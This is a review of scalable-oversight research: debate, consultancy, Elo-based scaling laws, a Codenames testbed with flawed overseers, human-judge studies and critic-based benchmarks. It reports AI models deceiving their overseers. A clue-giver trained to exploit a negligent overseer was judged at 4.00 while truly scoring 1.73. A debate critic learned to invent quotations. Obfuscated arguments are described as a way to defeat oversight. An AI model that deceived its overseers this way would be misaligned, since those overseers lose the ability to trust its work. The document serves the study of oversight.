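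An unaided score of 1.24 on this scale means that the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 81%, so debate had little room to help. The calculator did not create much of a gap. The experiment also relied on models that were prompted to lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that the average may matter less than the worst case, since a single harmful answer that gets past the judge could do serious damage.

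### Oversight as a contest of skill

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the gap between supervisor and model widens. They treat oversight as a game and give each player an Elo rating, as in chess. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and the opponent $E_H$, then

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An overseer who is 100 points ahead wins 64% of the time.

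Skill at a particular game depends on general ability *g*, for which they used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They describe the relation with a line that is flat at both ends:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g-g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

A player whose general ability is below $g_1$ is too weak for the game, like a toddler at chess. Above $g_2$, more ability brings no advantage, as when two perfect players play tic-tac-toe. Between these points, the slope α measures how much general ability helps. The flat parts correspond to GPQA being too hard for GPT-4 and too easy for later models.

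In their debate game, two models defended opposite answers over three rounds and a third judged. They drew 20 questions from each of four sets, including QuALITY and TruthfulQA. On three of the four sets, more capable models were better judges but not better debaters, which is hopeful for oversight if this pattern continues. Yet they estimate that with an overseer 400 points below the model in general ability, oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin.

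That estimate is an extrapolation. The tested models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, and straight lines fitted to 20 questions per set are weak evidence of what happens outside that range. The framework is more useful than the estimate because it requires experimenters to measure several gaps and look for the point where a judge stops being useful.

### A word game with adjustable flaws

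Games let the experimenter choose exactly how the overseer is weak. *Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* uses a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A player sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses the words in order of similarity to the clue until it reaches a bad one. The score is the number of good words it guessed.

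The overseers are also programs. One has no flaws, a "negligent" one ignores two of the bad words, and a "biased" one considers them but halves their similarity to the clue. In direct scoring, the overseer estimates the score itself. In consultancy, the clue-giver lists the words its clue is meant to suggest, and the overseer checks that list against the bad words. In the critique method, another model points out bad words that the guesser might choose first, and the overseer checks only those warnings.

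The researchers trained Llama 2 models to please these overseers. In some runs they also rewarded deception, meaning clues that the flawed overseer rated more highly than a flawless one would have. The table shows the average true score, with scores from those runs in brackets.

| Method | No flaw | Negligent | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 3.29 | 2.78 (1.73) | 2.69 (1.46) |
| Consultancy | 3.11 | 2.70 (2.35) | 2.76 (2.38) |
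| Critiques | 2.95 (2.87) | 2.95 (2.87) | 2.60 (2.40) |

When the clue-giver was trained under direct scoring to deceive a negligent overseer, its true score fell to 1.73, while the overseer believed it was 4.00. Critiques eliminated this weakness, because an overseer who only has to check specific warnings doesn't have to look through the bad words. But they didn't correct for a biased overseer, who misjudges the warnings too.

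Rewarding deception is a good idea in any testbed, because otherwise a method can pass merely because the model never happened to find a way to exploit the overseer. However, the results are clean because the researchers wrote both an overseer with a specific weakness and a method that bypasses it. They acknowledge that the code alone determines whether the method covers the weakness. The experiment can show that training works under such a method and how strong the incentive to cheat must be, but nobody knows which flaws to program into a simulated person.

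*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes another testbed, in which agents argue about what an image shows by revealing small parts of it to a judge. The experimenters vary how strongly the agents optimise their choices.

### From checkable tasks to science and policy

A judge who could run the checker would need no oversight method. Elasky and colleagues had judges assess programs without access to the tests, which a real supervisor would run. In the DeepMind experiment, training on the recorded answers beat debate, and Kenton and colleagues say that anyone who had such answers would use them directly. These tasks are useful only as stand-ins for tasks that have no checker.

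These tasks are useful stand-ins because a program can grade the huge number of answers that a training run produces, which a panel of chemists could not. The experimenter can also gradually weaken the judge while keeping everything else the same. Failures on these tasks are especially informative. If a critic can win with capital letters and invented quotations in mathematics, where every step is definite, the same tactics will probably work at least as well where standards are vaguer.

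Successes on code are weaker evidence that debate will work in other subjects, because objections to a program are unusually easy to settle. When a critic names an input on which the code gives the wrong output, the judge can trace the code to confirm it. A judge who doesn't know chemistry can't confirm in a similar way that a ring forms in the bromopropanoic acid question. Debate on code therefore tests only whether judges make good use of objections they can check.

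Kenton and colleagues point out that mathematics problems are harder to judge in one respect. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, so even after finding a flaw in the reasoning, the judge may still have to work out the answer alone. If the task were to judge the reasoning, confirming the flaw would be enough. Their experiment may therefore underestimate how much debate could help on tasks where the argument matters more than a final number.

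Jiang and colleagues stuck to expert questions because they wanted judges who lacked the ability to answer, not just access to a document. Besides GPQA, they used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines. They chose these sets because strong models still made many mistakes on them. They then kept only the questions that exactly one of two models got right, which left 620. This filter can be applied to any set, but it leaves few questions when the set is saturated. Two models with seven errors each on GPQA Diamond would leave at most 14.

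Jiang and colleagues' results are harder to interpret when no program can check the answers. After debates about questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the judges chose the recorded answer only 33–44% of the time, although it was always one of the two being debated. The debates may have misled them, but some of the recorded answers may also be wrong, since experts dispute roughly 15% of them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that natural disagreements are harder to match with a well-defined truth. On a well-tested programming problem, there would be much less doubt about whether the judges or the recorded answer was wrong.

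Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. If they are right, a small Gemini model judging a larger one is fairly close to that future situation, and the main uncertainty is the task. For tasks without clear answers, they suggest training with small models and treating the answers of a stronger model that took no part in the training as correct. This would bring back the circularity of letting strong models correct an answer key.

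*Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* suggests that anyone who expects a result to carry over to a real task should say which weakness of the overseer the method made up for, and why it would do the same in that task. In its example of a draft law, an AI could read every clause and predict the consequences, which would help an overseer who skims the text or fails to think ahead. The overseer would still have to decide whether those consequences serve the law's aims, and in the word game neither consultancy nor critiques corrected a biased overseer.

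## 2025 and 2026: human judges, recent discoveries and tests without an answer key

Most of the experiments on code, puzzles and games used language models as judges, so they provide little evidence about how well people would judge. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 used human judges again, on questions whose answers the experimenters knew. Other researchers worked without a fixed answer key.

### Debates about technologies that already exist

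For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues wanted claims that people might have an opinion about without knowing the facts. They picked ten developments in science and technology, including nuclear fusion, images of black holes, planets around other stars and supersonic aircraft. Some are recent and others are older (Concorde entered service in 1976), but scientists had settled the basic facts of all ten. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, or paid for exploratory research and lost interest when such flights seemed unviable.

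Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds, in at most 100 words per turn. Each judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. For comparison, other judges took part in consultancy with assigned roles, in which they questioned a single copy. The researchers recruited the judges online and asked them not to look anything up. Across five experiments, the researchers kept 507 participants, but the main result is based on data from 92.

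| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The scores in the last two rows are from before the discussion, when those judges had only read a debate, as had the 92 judges in the second row. The gain in the second row was significant (p = .028), but 16 points is probably an overestimate because those judges happened to start well below chance. The three debate groups together went from 48% to 59%.

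Debate moved judges towards the truth. Of the judges who started with the false statement, 35% switched after a debate, compared with 16% of those who started with the true one. After consultancy, the two rates were 41% and 44%. Consultancy also raised judges' confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although it made them no more accurate.

Still, a supervisor who is right 59% of the time is not much use. Judges in the experiments on hidden stories had reached 84% and 88% accuracy, but they had verified quotations to rely on, while the debaters here had nothing to quote. Combining the votes of three judges, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate made them more confident but did not help.

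The choice of topics weakens the result further. In all ten, one debater had to argue from the true general position that scientists or engineers have achieved something, and the other from the false position that they have not. In the debate about supersonic flight, the truthful debater could name Concorde and the year it entered service, while its opponent had to argue that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Judges who trust whichever side gives more names and dates would do well on such pairs without following the argument. The experiment can't show whether debate would stop people from believing in an achievement that never happened, which is the problem they would face if an AI system exaggerated its own results.

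Ten topics are also too few to show how widely the benefit applies. The average could look the same if debate helped a great deal on three or four of them and not at all on the rest. No experts checked the statements, and a bioengineer might dispute the claim that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. Anyone with a search engine could probably settle most of the pairs in minutes, so the questions lack the resistance to searching that Rein's team paid so much to establish for GPQA. But they will remain usable as models improve, just as GPQA has for experiments with human judges and assigned roles.

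The questions were much less suitable for model judges, whose training data probably included the facts. Before reading anything, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93%. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, made no significant difference for four other commercial models, and lowered the accuracy of the small open model Gemma 3 4B from 72% to 48%.

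Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a false belief about the topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 started at 13% and fell to 8% after the debates. But the instructions asked it both to answer from that point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough, so it may have just stayed in character. Model judges with assigned personas had done better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where they reached 78.5% after debates about COVID-19, compared with 70.1% for people. The two studies give opposite impressions of role-playing models, which is another reason not to use them as substitutes for people.

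### When the AI is right three times out of four

People who consult a real assistant usually expect it to be right. The 2025 study *Confirmation bias*, led by Gabriel Recchia, who also led *FindTheFlaws*, examined how this expectation affects oversight. It used two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban instead of questions from GPQA. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of them, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

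The researchers had first reanalysed the data of Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the gap was larger, at 3.6 and 5.8 messages. This suggests that some of the participants' success came from answering the questions they knew and copying the assistant on the rest. That strategy stops working once the model can answer every question the person can. The evidence is indirect, because people also send more messages about harder questions, and the pattern did not appear on QuALITY.

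In the first of the new experiments, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. They were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying GPT-3.5's answers. Half of them first read arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. That half scored 73% after the conversation and the other half 69%, and the arguments helped mainly on the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong. The researchers had not planned to compare those questions separately, but the result agrees with what Kenton and colleagues found for model judges in open debate.

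Participants overcame a wrong first answer from GPT-3.5 in 72 conversations. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer when participants asked, so they had no error to catch. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Neither technique would work well against a model that is consistently wrong or lies competently.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the points were likely to help.

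Web research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They seem to have looked up its claims, found that some were true and taken this as support for its conclusion. In the bromopropanoic acid question, a judge searching the web would find that incoming groups do usually attack from behind, and could then easily accept the wrong answer.

Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group was small, and two others in it did very badly, but reading the AI's answer first may have kept some capable people from finding its mistakes.

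This problem grows as models improve, even for an unbiased judge. If a model is right 75% of the time, an objection justifies rejecting its answer only if the objection is more than 3 times as likely to arise when the answer is wrong as when it is right. For GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond, the threshold is 26, the same as for outperforming a judge who copies the model's answers. A sensible judge would dismiss most objections to such a model, and confirmation bias would lead real judges to dismiss even more.

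Judges may form this expectation without seeing the model's answer. The researchers give the example of a judge who must decide whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to be aligned, and who knows beforehand what the model will claim and may also know that the company hopes it is true. They want oversight experiments to include judges who start out with this bias, and to compare each method with open consultancy. In 2025, they knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues does not fill that gap, because its consultants had assigned roles.

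Such experiments are expensive. The freelancers earned at least $840 each, or about $89,000 in total, which is three-quarters of what it cost to build GPQA.

### Answers that stand until a critic refutes them

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, prepare for a time when people can no longer write hard enough questions or check the answers. In their scheme, an answer counts as correct unless a critic can point to a specific fault that a judge is able to confirm. It works as follows:

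1. Model A writes a question and its own answer.
2. All the other models look for faults in both. If the judges uphold even one objection, the question drops out.
3. Model B answers the question. If it gives up, A wins.
4. A either accepts B's answer, in which case B wins, or names a fault. The fault may be an error or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check.
5. A and B may argue about the fault for up to five turns each. The remaining models then vote on it, and a person decides if they disagree.

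In the flawed solution about the operation $a*b = a+b+3$, a critic would point to the line with the missing 3, and the judge could confirm the error with one addition, without assessing the whole solution. The judge could reject a false objection just as easily. If a critic denied that −3 is the neutral element, the judge could work out that $(-3)*a = -3+a+3 = a$.

The results of many such contests produce a ranking. The chance that model *B*'s answer to question *q* survives is

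$$P(\text{answer stands}) = \sigma(\beta_B - \theta_q)$$

where $\beta_B$ is the model's strength and $\theta_q$ the question's difficulty. Both are estimated from the results, so nobody has to say in advance which questions are hard.

Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. The models wrote 352 mathematics questions, and people with advanced degrees spent about 90 hours settling the disputes. The resulting ranking of the models correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with their results on three mathematics competitions. The ranking hardly changed when a single model replaced the people as final judge, even when that model was GPT-3.5.

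That last result is hopeful for oversight because GPT-3.5 is far weaker than the models whose disputes it judged. But nobody had trained those models to win. In DeepMind's debate training experiment, a critic rewarded for persuading a weak judge learned to make up quotations. A weak model and a person could also agree because the same bad argument fooled them both.

Using this scheme to test oversight methods would be circular, like testing debate with an answer key that debate had corrected. If no critic noticed an error, the answer would be labelled correct, and a judge who missed the same error would be scored as right. Marro and colleagues do not propose this use, and they distinguish ranking models, which is their aim, from supervising them.

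But some of the labels are trustworthy. As long as judges never uphold a false objection, every answer they reject for a specific error is wrong, though one they reject for a gap may still be right. Rejections for specific errors could therefore keep supplying examples of models' own mistakes, with the fault already located. The best models now make almost no such mistakes on GPQA Diamond. An experimenter could mix the answers with confirmed errors with answers known to be correct, show them to new judges, and measure how many errors they catch under each method. The catch rates would be too high, because the collection would contain only mistakes that some critic had found and could demonstrate.

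Marro and colleagues also point out that stronger critics can challenge the same answers later. This would help catch the harder mistakes. If no critic refuted an answer in 2026 but a better one did in 2027, the first round of oversight missed an error. The share of such answers would be a minimum estimate of that round's failure rate.

There is some evidence that the scheme missed errors. Of the pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 4% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The rate was 14–18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. Marro and colleagues think the lower rate among frontier models suggests that the scheme misses fewer errors as models improve. But strong models could also be making the same mistakes, in which case their answers would agree and comparing them would not reveal the errors.

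The method works only where a critic can briefly demonstrate a fault, as in mathematics or code. In the bromopropanoic acid question, a critic could correctly object that a ring forms first, but a judge who doesn't know chemistry could not confirm this. Much of GPQA's usefulness came from questions like this one, on which the method does not work.

Some questions have no correct answer that a critic could defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective and moral questions. The researchers first recorded which position a model held, then gave it a judge with the opposite opinion and let it choose a side. This measures a kind of honesty, namely whether a model defends its own view or the judge's, but not whether debate improves anyone's judgment. In 2026, Carro and colleagues used questions with known answers because a change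 in a judge's opinion need not be an improvement.

### What funders and laboratories have asked for

*Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the tests the institute wants from outside researchers. UK AISI is most concerned about AI systems that will carry out AI research, where much of the work has no single correct result. One benchmark it requests would measure whether a reward model can tell good research advice from bad. UK AISI also wants the benchmark's makers to show that scores don't simply rise with computing power and with training on checkable tasks. GPQA and QuALITY would both fail that requirement, since Ren and colleagues found that scores correlated with training compute at 77% for GPQA and 92% for QuALITY.

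*DeepResearch RewardBench*, a benchmark from November 2026, comes close to this request. It tests reward models on long research reports, which also have no single correct version. But reporting what is known is a different task from advising a researcher on what to try next. Advice is easier to test in one way, because somebody can eventually run the experiment and see whether the advice was good.

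UK AISI also wants realistic problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. Increasing model size alone would not saturate such a set, and models would keep making mistakes for judges to catch. But the set would need an exceptionally reliable answer key, because wrong answers in the key can produce the same pattern, as Land and Bikel's work on GPQA showed.

Another request is for debate questions on which a dishonest system could use "obfuscated arguments", which are built so that an honest opponent cannot efficiently show where the mistake is, even if it knows the conclusion is false. Such arguments would also defeat the scheme of Marro and colleagues, which accepts any answer whose faults nobody can locate. Letting critics object to gaps helps them expose missing steps, but not an error spread across hundreds of steps that are all present. These questions would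 let experimenters test the forms of debate that theorists have proposed to resist this tactic.

The institute asks for tests in which the judge sees only part of what an agent does, and cites the earlier hidden-passage debates of Michael and colleagues, which used stories, as an example. Applying the idea to agents would make it more realistic, since a supervisor can rarely read everything an agent did over a day's work.

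Researchers have gone furthest towards meeting Anthropic's 2025 request for testbeds with a true reward signal, *R\**, and a flawed one, *R*, where the aim is to construct a better signal, *R′*, without access to *R\**. DeepMind's debate training experiment and the word game with negligent and biased overseers both have this structure. In DeepMind's experiment, *R* is the weak judge's votes on a lone solver, *R\** is the recorded answers, and *R′* is the votes after criticism, which recovered about 45% of the lost accuracy. In both cases, though, the flawed supervisor was a program or a small model. To study human errors, experimenters would need a large record of human judgments on questions with reliable answers, but the human studies so far have produced a few hundred to a few thousand judgments each.

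Anthropic also recommends work on easy-to-hard generalization, in which researchers train a model only on tasks easy enough for people to label reliably and then test it on hard ones. GPQA Diamond could still supply the hard tasks for a model of GPT-4o's strength, since researchers need the answer key only to compute the final score. They would need another source of hard tasks for the best models.
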